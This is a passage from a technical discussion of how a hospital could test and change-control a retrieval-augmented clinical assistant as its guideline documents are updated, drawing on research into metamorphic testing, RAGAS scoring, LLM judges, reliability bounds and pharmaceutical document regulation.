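Comparing old and new prompts separates reusable tests from retestable ones. To find the obsolete ones, the hospital also needs to know which text supports each approved answer. Pharmacists can mark that text when they approve the answer. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a test set that employees of a telecommunications company built this way. They wrote 96 questions about 479 internal documents and marked between 1 and 202 words of supporting text for each answer.

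Ouyang and colleagues use such links to keep *HoH*, their Wikipedia benchmark, up to date. When a sentence changes between months, their software looks for questions whose stored evidence matches the old version. A language model then writes a new answer, and the old one stays on record, marked as outdated. In each of the four months after the first, 2% to 4% of the existing questions needed new answers. At that rate the hospital would revise roughly 10 to 16 of its 400 approved answers a month. Doses are probably more stable, though, because every fact in *HoH* had already changed at least once.

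Most edits to a document change no facts, so the software filters them. Simple rules discarded about 75% of the changed sentences, and a small language model discarded 86% of the rest. The model classified 96.8% of a test sample correctly. The simple rules would be unsafe for a hospital to copy because they discard any edit that only adds or only deletes words, such as inserting "not" or removing "except in pregnancy". They also treat a one-character change as a spelling correction unless it involves a number, so they would discard a change from "µg" to "mg". A research team can tolerate losing some real changes because it only needs enough of them to fill a benchmark.

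Even a perfect filter would miss some outdated answers. If the new guideline arrives as a separate file and the old one stays in place, no marked sentence changes. Some approved answers also have no source text. The documents held no answer to 15 of Brabant's questions, so the right response was "I don't know". A new document might answer one of these questions, but no link would connect the two, so someone still has to read the document.

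Letting the assistant answer the obsolete questions and storing its replies as the new expected answers would be quicker, but could preserve its errors. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this shortcut in programming. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects and had a language model write regression tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault: they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced it.

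The researchers used only faults that the projects' own tests had missed, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary code. But the same thing could easily happen in the hospital. Suppose the assistant mixes the two guidelines and answers "20 mg, or 40 mg if a doctor agrees". If software stores that as the expected answer, every later test will count the correct answer as a failure. A pharmacist should write the new expected answer from the guideline, preferably before seeing the assistant's.

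### Checking the change instead of the answer

Metamorphic testing needs no expected answer. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test a calculator by checking that it gives the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3.

Kim and colleagues apply this to documents. Let S be the whole assistant and δ a change that turns the documents C into C′. For each δ they define a metamorphic relation P_δ that should hold between the answers before and after:

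P_δ(S(q, C), S(q, C′))

If δ leaves the evidence for an answer intact, the assistant's answers before and after δ should mean the same thing. If δ alters the relevant fact, the second answer should reflect the change. In a test copy of the knowledge base, the hospital could turn the guideline's dosing table into a list and check that the assistant still answers 20 mg. It could then change the figure to 15 mg and check that the assistant answers 15 mg. The hospital doesn't need an approved answer for the first check, so it could run that check on any question its staff asked last year.

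Kim and colleagues wrote 11 mutation operators, small programs that each make one kind of change.

| Group | Operators |
|---|---|
| Noise | Add off-topic sentences; add on-topic filler without facts; add scrambled sentences; add fragments of code or data; add typing errors; add a statement that contradicts the correct fact |
| Cutting into passages | Merge neighbouring passages; split passages; shift the places where the cuts fall |
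| Retrieval settings | Replace the embedding model; change k |

The six noise operators alter text, as an update does. Shifting the chunk boundaries imitates inserting a warning near the top of a guideline, which moves the boundaries in the rest of the document. Replacing the embedding model or changing k, the number of passages retrieved, is by contrast an engineering change.

The tester can apply the operators before retrieval, by changing the documents, rebuilding the index and running the whole assistant, or after it, by altering the retrieved passages just before the generator receives them. Altering the passages takes less work, and any fault it reveals must lie in the generator. All 11 operators work before retrieval, but merging passages and the two changes of settings don't make sense after it, so each question gets 11 + 8 = 19 altered versions. With 300 questions from each of five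 datasets, that made 28,500 tests. Four of the datasets contain questions that ask for figures from financial documents. The fifth, RepLiQA, contains questions about invented people and places, with answers in prose.

The table shows the share of tests that violated the relation, as a range across the five datasets.

| Change | Documents altered | Retrieved passages altered |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statement | 11.5–27.6% | 18.0–27.0% |
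| Shifted cuts | 7.3–11.0% | 1.3–8.3% |
| Typing errors | 2.3–9.0% | 1.9–9.7% |
| Average of all operators | 6.0–8.1% | 4.9–10.2% |

One RepLiQA question was about an obstacle that a runner called Emily had faced in her marathon training. The assistant answered correctly that she had sprained her ankle. The researchers then changed where they cut the document into pieces, without changing any facts in it. This time the assistant retrieved a different piece of the same story and answered that she had struggled to fit training around a full-time job.

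Testing at only one point would have missed many faults. On the financial datasets, 12% to 18% of all faults appeared at both points, compared with 45% on RepLiQA, where each question concerns one short document.

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the faults by retrieving more passages, using a stronger generator, or having a language model re-rank the evidence. For 43.1% of the faults, at least one of these methods worked. The share was 47% to 63% on the financial datasets but only 10.2% on RepLiQA, whose prose answers are closer to what a nurse would read.

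### Why scores for single answers miss these faults

Many teams test retrieval-augmented assistants with RAGAS, a set of automatic scores that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed for cases where nobody has written reference answers. To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

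To score answer relevance, the model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the software measures how similar they are to the real question. By design, this score does not measure whether the answer is true.

Suppose passages from the old training handout fill the top five results and the assistant answers 40 mg. The passages support the only statement in the answer, so faithfulness is 1/1, a perfect score. The answer also addresses the question directly. The calculation does not include the new guideline, because the retriever did not return it.

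Another RAGAS score, *Context Recall*, does use a reference answer. It is the share of the reference's claims that the retrieved passages support. But if the reference still gives 40 mg, retrieving the old handout scores 1 and retrieving the new guideline scores 0, so Context Recall has the same problem as the regression test.

Kim and colleagues compared four RAGAS scores with their own method, using the known correct answers to decide which alarms were real. They reported F1, which combines the share of real faults a method finds with the share of its alarms that are real. A perfect method has an F1 of 1. Their method scored 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the other four datasets. The best RAGAS result was 0.570, for context recall on RepLiQA.

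This comparison makes metamorphic testing look better than it should, because the researchers had already discarded every question the assistant did not answer correctly. If the first answer is known to be right and the documents still support it, checking that the second answer matches the first is the same as checking that it is right. On the financial datasets, where software compares numbers exactly, a score of 1.000 was guaranteed, and the researchers acknowledge that they expected it. An ordinary regression test with up-to-date expected answers would have done as well. RAGAS scored answers without using the earlier answer, so its low results do show that scoring one answer on its own is a poor way to find faults caused by an update.

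The hospital could not easily rule out wrong answers by checking that the assistant's answer stays the same when someone reformats the new guideline. If the assistant wrongly gave 40 mg both before and after the reformatting, the test would still pass.

### How well the relations fit a real update

The contradictory statements produced the most violations and are the hardest to interpret. The operator adds a false statement and leaves the true one in place. Kim and colleagues count the test as passed if the assistant adopts the false statement, points out the conflict or declines to answer, and as a fault if it keeps its original answer. But a hospital assistant that sticks to the current guideline when a stray handout contradicts it is right. The researchers seem to take both views. One of their examples of a fault is an assistant that ignored a false statement about a yoga studio, while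 an example of a failed repair is a stronger model that believed a false statement about an app.

A relation for the hospital would have to specify which document has authority. If the approved guideline changes, the answer should follow it. If a handout disagrees with the guideline, the dose in the answer should stay the same. Declining to answer should not count as a pass after the guideline changes, because the nurse still needs the new dose.

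Most guideline revisions replace or delete facts, but none of the 11 operators does either. Real revisions would make better tests. *VersionRAG* comes with 100 questions on 34 files of software documentation, including ten about changes not announced in the documents. The medical reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected, each with dated official sources, could serve the same purpose. The hospital could also restore last year's documents, apply an update it has since checked thoroughly, and test whether the answers change as they should.

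The default setting of k = 1 also limits what the results show. A small change in ranking can replace all of the generator's evidence when it has one passage, but usually replaces only a fifth when it has five. Raising k to 3 repaired about a third of the faults that came from altered documents, so some of these faults may be rare in an assistant like the hospital's. But an assistant that retrieves only one passage seldom has to reconcile two guidelines, which is a common problem when k is 5.

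The choice of questions affects the rates in both directions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly in all ten runs and that the generator got wrong without documents. This removed the questions with the least stable answers, so the rates may be too low for a realistic mixture. But the researchers did not subtract ordinary variation between runs, as the measure of excess churn does, so the rates may also include failures that would have happened with identical documents. A question that the assistant answers correctly 97% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all ten runs (0.97¹⁰), and would then fail 3% of later tests even if the documents stayed the same. Several of the rates for typing errors on the financial datasets are also about 3%.

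### Language models as judges

Software can compare two numbers, but a person or a model has to judge whether two pieces of prose mean the same thing. On RepLiQA, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for this judgment. The model also wrote the answers and the contradictory statements, and it decided whether each alteration had left the evidence intact, which determined the relation that applied.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 RepLiQA pairs by hand. They agreed with each other on 98% to 99% of the labels and with the model judge on 93% to 95%. Agreement can be high simply because faults are rare. If 9% of pairs are faults, a judge that passes every pair agrees with people 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.68 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample contained only four violations, too few to show how many faults the judge misses.

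In seven of the eight disagreements, the model judged two answers equivalent and the people judged them different, typically because one had left out a detail. The answer on drug B that loses its painkiller warning has the same kind of omission. When the researchers repeated 100 verdicts five times each, six verdicts changed between pass and fail at least once.

Other studies suggest that model judges do best on short factual answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was at least 98.5% accurate on short answers from Wikipedia. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of RAGAS for the programming language R, reports that the scores matched human annotators in 80.0% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the score and the experiment. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes a system that generated its own documents and questions, ran 72,000 tests and reported 21,633 failures. Its judge had a precision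 of 80.6%, so about one in five of those failures was probably a false alarm. Precision doesn't measure missed faults, which are more dangerous than false alarms that waste a pharmacist's time.

Brabant advises teams to check any automatic score against human ratings on their own data. At the telecommunications company, scores that ignored the reference answer correlated only weakly with human ratings, while some that used it correlated strongly. Brabant also warns that a strong correlation can mislead when it is measured on only one system. A score that measured only how easy each question was would correlate with human ratings, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same marks. The hospital wants to compare snapshots, so it should test its judge on pairs of answers to the same question. Pharmacists could delete a warning from one answer, change a unit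 in another, and count how many of these faults the judge catches.

### Testing the parts and the whole

Some checks need no judge at all. Xu and colleagues recommend testing at three levels: single modules, such as the embedding model, then components, such as retrieval, then the complete system. For the update on drug A, the hospital might run these tests:

| Level | Test | If it fails, look at |
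|---|---|---|
| Module | The dose and the guideline's date are in the same passage, and the index holds no passages from withdrawn files | Cutting and indexing |
| Component: retrieval | The question returns the passage that contains "20 mg" | The retriever, or old documents that outrank the new one |
| Component: generation | Given one current and one outdated passage, the generator answers 20 mg | The generator or its prompt |
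| System | The nurse's question gets a complete and correct answer | How the parts work together |

Ordinary code can run the module and retrieval tests in seconds and return a definite pass or fail. The retrieval test relies on the links between answers and sources. It should look for the marked words, not just the right document, because a search could return the guideline's introduction and miss the dose. When Brabant scored retrieval by whether it found the right document, the scores barely correlated with human ratings of the answers (0.05). Scoring by how many of the marked words it found raised the correlation to 0.35.

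That correlation is still modest, so good retrieval does not guarantee a good answer, and the hospital also needs the system test. Xu and colleagues suggest running a new version alongside the old one on real questions, without showing its answers to users. The hospital could compare the two versions' answers to check that the update did not change unrelated ones.

They also advise keeping the old test sets when adding new ones, to check that the assistant still works on earlier subjects. This is good advice as long as someone keeps the old answers correct. Xu and colleagues took some of the test answers for an assistant that helps tax professionals from certified replies on a national tax office's forum. The assistant collects new government material every week, so its knowledge base could include a new ruling while the test set still held a reply certified under the old rules.

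## How many tests does each update need?

Suppose the hospital has corrected its expected answers and added the new guideline, and the assistant then answers all 400 questions correctly. It may still make mistakes, because an assistant that gets one answer in 200 wrong would pass all 400 tests about 13% of the time.

### When every test passes

Let p be the share of questions the assistant would answer wrongly in use. If each test is an independent draw from those questions, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

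(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The table assumes that hospital staff ask 100,000 questions a year and that a pharmacist reads one answer a minute.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on p | Wrong answers a year at that limit | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 1 h 40 min |
| 400 | 0.75% | 750 | 6 h 40 min |
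| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50 h |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 500 h |

With no failures among the 400 tests, the limit is 0.75%. One failure would raise it to about 1.2%. If the judge catches only 80% of wrong answers, the limit is 0.94% even when it finds no failures.

The formula also requires a sample of real use, but the hospital's 400 questions were chosen by pharmacists. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults, which favours hard or suspicious cases, from testing to estimate how often users will meet a failure. The two can give very different results. Zhao cites a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Over 50 years, removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure, while removing one fault that causes a failure every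 five years would prevent ten. To estimate p, the hospital should draw its questions at random from the log of what staff asked.

It is harder to make the questions independent. If the 400 questions covered 50 guidelines, with eight questions on each, and all eight always passed or failed together, the hospital would in effect have run only 50 tests, and the limit would be about 6%. Real questions are less closely linked, but some will rely on the same passage and so may fail together.

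Repeating the same questions after every update also biases the estimate of p. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* attributes this bias in reused regression tests to programmers making changes in response to earlier test results. If pharmacists edit documents until all 400 answers are right, they can no longer infer much about other questions from that result. The 400 questions are still useful for finding faults, but estimating p requires new ones.

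### A trial with no hallucinations

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines published by NICE, which issues national guidance in England, and from part of the British National Formulary, a standard reference on medicines. AutoMedica tested it in a pilot run by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), each doctor received a randomly assigned clinical question and answered it with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. People then checked every output for hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that were false or did not come from the stated sources.

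Based on pilot work, the team expected no hallucinations from SmartGuideline and a hallucination rate of about 5% from ChatGPT-4o. They calculated that 203 responses from each would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference, and collected 436 from each.

| System | Hallucinations | No answer given |
|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

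This is strong evidence that SmartGuideline hallucinated less than ChatGPT-4o on these questions. It is weaker evidence about SmartGuideline's own failure rate, since 3/436 gives an upper limit of about 0.7%, or 700 hallucinations in 100,000 answers. That limit applies only if doctors at work ask similar questions. The trial's questions came from the guidance itself, so the documents normally contained an answer, which will not always be true on a ward.

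The limit also depends on what counts as a failure. The MHRA report treats a missing answer as having no clinical risk, because it gives the doctor nothing to act on. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that some participants disagreed, arguing that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination when the clinician doesn't know it is missing. If the five missing answers count as failures, the upper limit rises to about 2.4%. The trial counted an omission only when the system gave no answer at all, so those five would not include an answer on drug B that lost its painkiller warning.

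AutoMedica also put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each. The ten responses' similarity in meaning averaged 94% on one measure and 97% on another. These scores measure consistency, so a system that replied "40 mg" ten times would score very well whether or not that dose was correct. The 10,000 responses therefore can't reduce the upper limit to 3/10,000.

The 0.7% applies only to the version of AutoMedica tested in February 2025, with the documents it had then. An earlier prototype that could search only the NICE guidelines left 35 of 413 questions unanswered, or 8.5%. The MHRA report says that performance improved significantly once the developers added medicines data. Changing the documents can therefore change the failure rate substantially.

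### A year of weekly updates

Now suppose the hospital updates its documents every week and runs a statistical test each time, which wrongly reports a decline after 5% of harmless updates. If the 52 results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%,

and the hospital should expect two or three. Staff would have to investigate each one, and after a few they might start to ignore the alarms. The hospital could keep the yearly chance to about 5% by allowing each test a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a given decline, it would then need about 2.2 times as many questions per test.

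Repeated testing also makes a bad snapshot more likely to pass eventually. A snapshot with a failure rate of 0.75% has a 5% chance of passing all 400 fresh tests. If a team kept retesting after edits that left that rate unchanged, it would have a 93% chance of passing at least once within 52 attempts. The hospital should therefore record the failed attempts along with the successful one.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies a slower kind of failure, in which each update passes but the losses add up. It calls this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may be slightly worse than the last one and still count as "not inferior". Suppose the assistant answers 98% of questions correctly and the hospital accepts any update that scores no more than one percentage point below the last approved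 snapshot. Ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass, leaving accuracy at 93%. If the hospital instead compared every update with the original 98%, it would reject the third.

In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed a series of diagnostic models. Each was slightly worse than the last on one measure of accuracy and better by half as much on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one model to the next. A policy of comparing each model with the one before it consistently let both measures decline.

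A fixed baseline can let through updates that undo earlier improvements. If the assistant improves from 90% to 98%, an update that drops it back to 90% still matches the baseline. When Feng and colleagues simulated models that improved at first and then alternately got worse and better, the fixed baseline did worst of the policies that involved any testing. They propose requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a set period. In their simulations, this controlled bio-creep and kept most of the benefit from good updates. They assumed that patients and data stayed much the same over time.

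The hospital can't assume that, because updates to its documents change which answers are right. Any snapshot that gives the new maximum for drug A, for example, gains a point over the baseline. Enough of these gains could hide real losses elsewhere. Comparisons with the baseline should therefore use only questions whose correct answers have not changed, with separate tests for the rest. Regulators also worry about cumulative change, which affects what they will approve in advance.

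### Asking both snapshots the same questions

A test comparing two snapshots is much more sensitive if both answer the same questions. Suppose an update lowers accuracy from 97% to 96%. With a separate random sample for each snapshot, the hospital would need about 5,800 questions per snapshot to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Much of the difference in accuracy between the samples would arise because one happened to contain harder questions.

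If the hospital asks the same questions before and after the update, only answers that switch between right and wrong affect the comparison. If 1.5% switch from right to wrong and 0.5% from wrong to right, about 1,700 questions are enough. A pharmacist needs to read only the answers to questions whose retrieved passages changed, which the hospital can identify beforehand. If passages changed for 22 in 400 questions, as in the earlier example, that leaves about 94 of the 1,700, and reading both answers to each would take a little over three hours. Leaving out the other questions also removes switches that come only from the generator's random variation.

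*Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes this kind of comparison for ordinary software. Testers run both versions on random inputs from real use, treat the old version as a relative oracle, and adjust the old reliability estimate by the difference. The comparison can't reveal an error that both versions share.

### Rare and dangerous questions

A random sample of the log will contain mostly routine questions. Suppose 2% of questions concern drugs for which a wrong dose could kill. A sample of 400 would include about eight of them. If the assistant got all eight right, the upper limit on its failure rate for such questions would be 31%.

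The hospital could instead draw 200 questions from the dangerous group and 200 from the rest. If all passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.5% for each group. The hospital would know less about routine questions than before, but far more about those where a wrong answer could kill. To estimate the overall failure rate, it would weight the two results by each group's share of staff questions, 2% and 98%. Zhao points out that such weighting cannot make up for questions that the sample excludes altogether. For example, if the sample excluded all questions about children, the hospital could not use it to estimate how often the assistant fails on them.

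Each group can have its own maximum acceptable failure rate. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a customer-support assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. A hospital would want a much stricter maximum for lethal doses. A maximum of 0.1% would require 3,000 tests without a failure in that group alone, which is a good reason to display those doses from a checked table.

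### Does good service by the old snapshot count?

Testing each update from scratch seems wasteful if the old snapshot has worked well for a year. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report that IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think one could reasonably call this too strict, because small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do.

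Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much credit a new system can take from an old one. An assessor has to state two beliefs:

- a confidence c that the new system is no more likely to fail than the old one;
- something about the old system, such as 99% confidence that it fails on at most 0.1% of occasions.

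Many probability distributions fit these two beliefs. Instead of picking a convenient one, Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst result that any of them allows. If the old failure probability is known to be p_A, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

1 − c(1 − p_A).

With c = 90% and p_A = 0.1%, that is 10.1%. The figure is high because the assessor has 10% doubt about the new system and has stated nothing that rules out its failing every time. Testing soon rules that out. The next table uses c = 90% and the 99% confidence about the old system.

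| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The old system's record helps a great deal at first, but no amount of testing can bring the worst-case failure rate below 0.1%. This is because the new system may be exactly as good as the old one, and the old one may fail exactly 0.1% of the time. Going lower requires a stronger belief about the old system. If the assessor is 50% confident that it never fails, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the worst case down to about 0.004%. An engineer might defend that belief about a simple shutdown system, but could hardly defend it about a language model.

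Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new system is optimistic, even when an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The replacement may have removed only the worst possibilities, which tests would soon have exposed, and left moderately bad ones that can go undetected through thousands of tests. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 clean tests is 0.0026%, while reusing the old distribution gives about 0.0009%. They stress that these numbers are illustrative.

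More evidence about the old system can even make it harder to justify confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues consider a driverless car that moves from one city to another. As the car accumulates failure-free miles in the old city, the number it needs in the new one first falls, sometimes to zero, and then rises without limit. The number rises because an almost failure-free record gives more weight to the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in the old city but not in the new one, a possibility the assessor's stated beliefs had not excluded.

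The hospital would struggle to justify either belief. It could estimate c from past updates. If 10 of the last 100 made the assistant worse overall, 90% would be reasonable. But a year without complaints doesn't show that nothing failed, as the missing thyroid reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital showed.

A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by dividing the questions. As long as the generator stays the same, earlier test results still count in full wherever the whole prompt is unchanged, so only the other questions need new evidence. If they make up a share s of real use, and the assistant correctly answers a random sample of n of them, the update has raised the overall failure rate by at most about

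s × 3/n,

provided that the correct answers to the unchanged questions are still the same. For an update that affects 2% of questions, 60 clean tests limit the increase to 0.1 percentage points. Without the division, the hospital would need 3,000 clean tests to show an overall failure rate below 0.1%. The 60 should be in addition to a check of every affected question about a dangerous dose. After ten such updates, though, the allowances would add up to a full percentage point, on top of the 0.75% from the original 400 tests, and each of the ten limits would have had its own chance of being wrong. The hospital would need a fresh sample from the whole log well before then.

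## How can the documents themselves be put under change control?

Testing a snapshot of the knowledge base achieves little if anyone can add files to it afterwards. Drug manufacturers have strict rules for documents, because staff who follow a wrong instruction can ruin a batch of medicine. The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, says that authorised people should approve, sign and date every document that contains instructions. Each document needs a unique identifier and the date it takes effect. The manufacturer should also review its documents regularly and keep an inventory of them.

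An earlier edition of the chapter also called for systems to stop people using superseded documents by accident. With paper, someone could collect the old copies. But in the hospital, the old maximum for drug A is still in a training handout that nobody thinks of as a copy of the guideline.

Regulators are extending these rules to AI. A draft revision of *Chapter 4* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, would make manufacturers accountable for documents that AI produces and have them decide who owns data throughout its life. GMP Publishing gives the target for the revision as the last quarter of 2026. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a companion draft from July 2025, covers AI models. Under this draft, manufacturers should evaluate whether to retest after any change to a model, the surrounding system or the process it serves, and should fully justify any decision not to.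 An unchanged prompt would be a good justification for not retesting after a document update.

The draft would exclude large language models from all critical uses because the same input can give different outputs. At its *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development (Annex 22)* in summer 2026, the European Medicines Agency asked experts whether safeguards could make such uses acceptable. PharmTech (2026) reported in August that the agency was reconsidering its position.

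These rules produce approved documents, but the hospital also needs an approved snapshot. The guideline on drug A pushed the painkiller warning out of the answer on drug B even though every document was correct. In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, Köllisch and O'Connell (2026) discuss when a drug manufacturer should approve a new version of such a system. Köllisch, a consultant, would approve one after any change that could affect the model's behaviour, such as a new model or a new way of calculating vectors. These examples don't include a changed document, though it can affect answers just as much.

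### One guideline from receipt to release

Suppose the guideline that lowers the maximum for drug A arrives on a Monday and takes effect a week later.

| Step | What the hospital does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Check the source | Gets the file from the issuing body and confirms that it is the final version | A draft or altered copy enters the index |
| Name an owner | Makes one pharmacist responsible for the document and its next review | Nobody notices when the guideline goes out of date |
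| Record dates | Enters the effective date and the document it replaces in a register | Two versions count as current, or nurses read 20 mg a week early |
| Look for contradictions | Searches the other documents for the old dose | The training handout keeps 40 mg in the top five |
| Build a candidate snapshot | Creates a new index beside the one in use | Nurses get answers from a half-finished index |
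| Test | Compares prompts, then reads the answers whose evidence changed | The answer on drug B loses its warning |
| Approve | Has someone other than the owner accept the snapshot | One person's mistake goes straight to the wards |
| Release | Switches one ward to the new index, then the rest | A fault that the tests missed reaches everyone at once |
| Keep a way back | Leaves the old index ready for use | Staff have to repair a faulty index while nurses rely on it |

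Airlines' data suppliers follow several of the same steps for navigation databases. Contradictions are harder to find in prose than in those databases, but comparing vectors narrows the search. "The maximum is 40 mg" and "the maximum is 20 mg" usually have similar vectors, so passages that contradict a new one tend to be among its nearest neighbours. If the guideline has twelve passages and the software lists the 20 nearest old passages for each, a pharmacist has at most 240 pairs to check. A language model could sort the pairs first, and a plain text search for the drug's name would find some contradictions that the vector search misses. The pharmacist then corrects or withdraws each outdated passage, and those edits go into the same candidate snapshot.

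The hospital should test exactly the combination of documents it will release. Suppose the warning about drug B ranks fourth for its question, and two new guidelines each contain one passage that would outrank it. Either guideline alone pushes the warning down to fifth, where the generator still receives it. Together they push it to sixth, where the generator no longer receives it, so two teams that tested their guidelines separately would both miss the problem.

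Releasing a change in stages is of limited help. At 100,000 questions a year, a hospital with 20 wards gets about 14 questions a day from each. A one-day trial on one ward would expose an index that fails outright, but probably not the loss of a single warning. Staging also means that wards get different answers for a while. This hardly matters if the hospital has only reorganised its leaflets, but if a dose limit has changed, the assistant could give two different maximum doses for a patient on drug A who moves between wards. The hospital should therefore introduce a new dose limit on every ward at the same time.

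Restoring an old index can also cause harm. According to *Reindex an Elasticsearch index*, the instructions for the UK government's website search, staff who switch back lose any updates published in the meantime and have to send them again. Suppose the hospital lowers the dose of drug A on Tuesday, releases another update on Thursday, and finds on Friday that Thursday's was faulty. Restoring Monday's index would bring back the old dose of 40 mg. The hospital should save a copy before every update, so that it can restore Wednesday's index instead. If it has made other corrections since the faulty update, it should remove only the faulty documents and test the result as a new snapshot.

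### Old rules that people still need

People may still need the old guideline, even though deleting it seems the simplest way to stop the assistant answering 40 mg. A pharmacist investigating an overdose in March needs the maximum that applied in March, and an accountant correcting an old tax return needs the rules for that year. Under the European Commission's chapter, drug manufacturers keep the records of each batch for at least five years after certifying it or one year after it expires, whichever is later. An inspector can hardly judge those records without the instructions that applied when the factory made the batch.

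The hospital can instead keep every version and restrict which ones the retriever searches. Each version d gets a start date and an end date, which stays open until something replaces it. For a question about date t, the retriever searches only

C(t) = {d : start(d) ≤ t < end(d)}

The software filters passages by today's date for a nurse's ordinary question and by the date in March for the pharmacist's question. It must apply this filter before it selects the top five passages. If it filtered afterwards, and four of the five were copies of the old dose, the generator would receive only one passage.

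With this filter, the set of searchable documents can change overnight when a start date arrives, even though nobody has touched the index. The hospital should therefore run its tests beforehand with the date set to the following Monday. Filtering by date also wouldn't be enough if the new guideline let patients already taking 40 mg finish their course. Both limits would then apply at once to different patients, and a pharmacist would have to state that in the text.

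*VersionRAG* handles questions about a named version of a document or about changes between versions. The software builds a graph that links each document to its versions in order, and each version to its passages and changes. It takes the changes from a published change log or, if there is none, compares the two texts and has a language model describe the differences. For each question, a language model works out which version the user means and whether they want its content, a list of versions or a change. The software then looks up the versions or changes in the graph, or searches only the passages of that version.

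*VersionRAG* compares this system with ordinary retrieval on its own benchmark, using the language model DeepSeek-R1 70B for both:

| Type of question | Number | Ordinary retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, no version needed | 40 | 87.5% | 90% |
| Content of a particular version | 20 | 55% | 100% |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 35% | 100% |
| What changed | 20 | 25% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 58% | 90% |

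Almost all of the gain comes from the 60 questions about versions. On the other 40, VersionRAG answered only one more correctly. The same researchers built the system and wrote the questions. The gain also depended heavily on the language model. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored 55% and ordinary retrieval scored 47%. Another weak point is that a model has to read each document's title and version from its first pages. A hospital with a document register could supply those details itself.

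### Reconstructing an answer

Suppose a doctor reports in December that the assistant recommended 40 mg in June. To find out why, the hospital needs records of the documents and of everything else that shaped the answer.

| Record | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|
| The question, any earlier conversation, the time and the answer | What the doctor read |
| The finished prompt | What the generator received |
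| The identifier, version and hash of each retrieved document | Whether these were the approved versions |
| The index and the version of the embedding model | Whether the retriever could have found the new guideline |
| k, the date filter and any re-ranking settings | Why the retriever chose these passages |
| The generator's version, temperature and server settings | Whether a repeated run is a fair comparison |

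A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. The hospital has to store the answer because running the assistant again may produce different wording. Köllisch recommends a similar record that also includes the user's identity and access rights, which can limit the documents the assistant may search.

The finished prompt shows which passages were given to the generator, but not which ones the retriever left out. If the new guideline is missing from the prompt, the investigator needs the old index to find out whether the guideline was absent from the index or ranked too low to be included.

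*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these controls in one design. PromptOwl, the company where Sulpovar works, develops the accompanying software. Each document is either a draft or published, and assistants normally receive only published ones. In "governed" mode, a reviewer other than the author must approve every version. A hospital would have to turn this mode on, because the software approves new documents automatically by default.

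ContextNest protects each document's history with a chain of hashes. For version n,

Hₙ = SHA-256(Hₙ₋₁ : content hash : version number : editor : time)

where SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating a hash. Because each code depends on the previous one, someone who secretly altered version 3 would break the chain from that point on. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that a person with full access to the files could alter the hashes as well. The hospital could guard against this by keeping a copy of the latest hash where its editors cannot change it.

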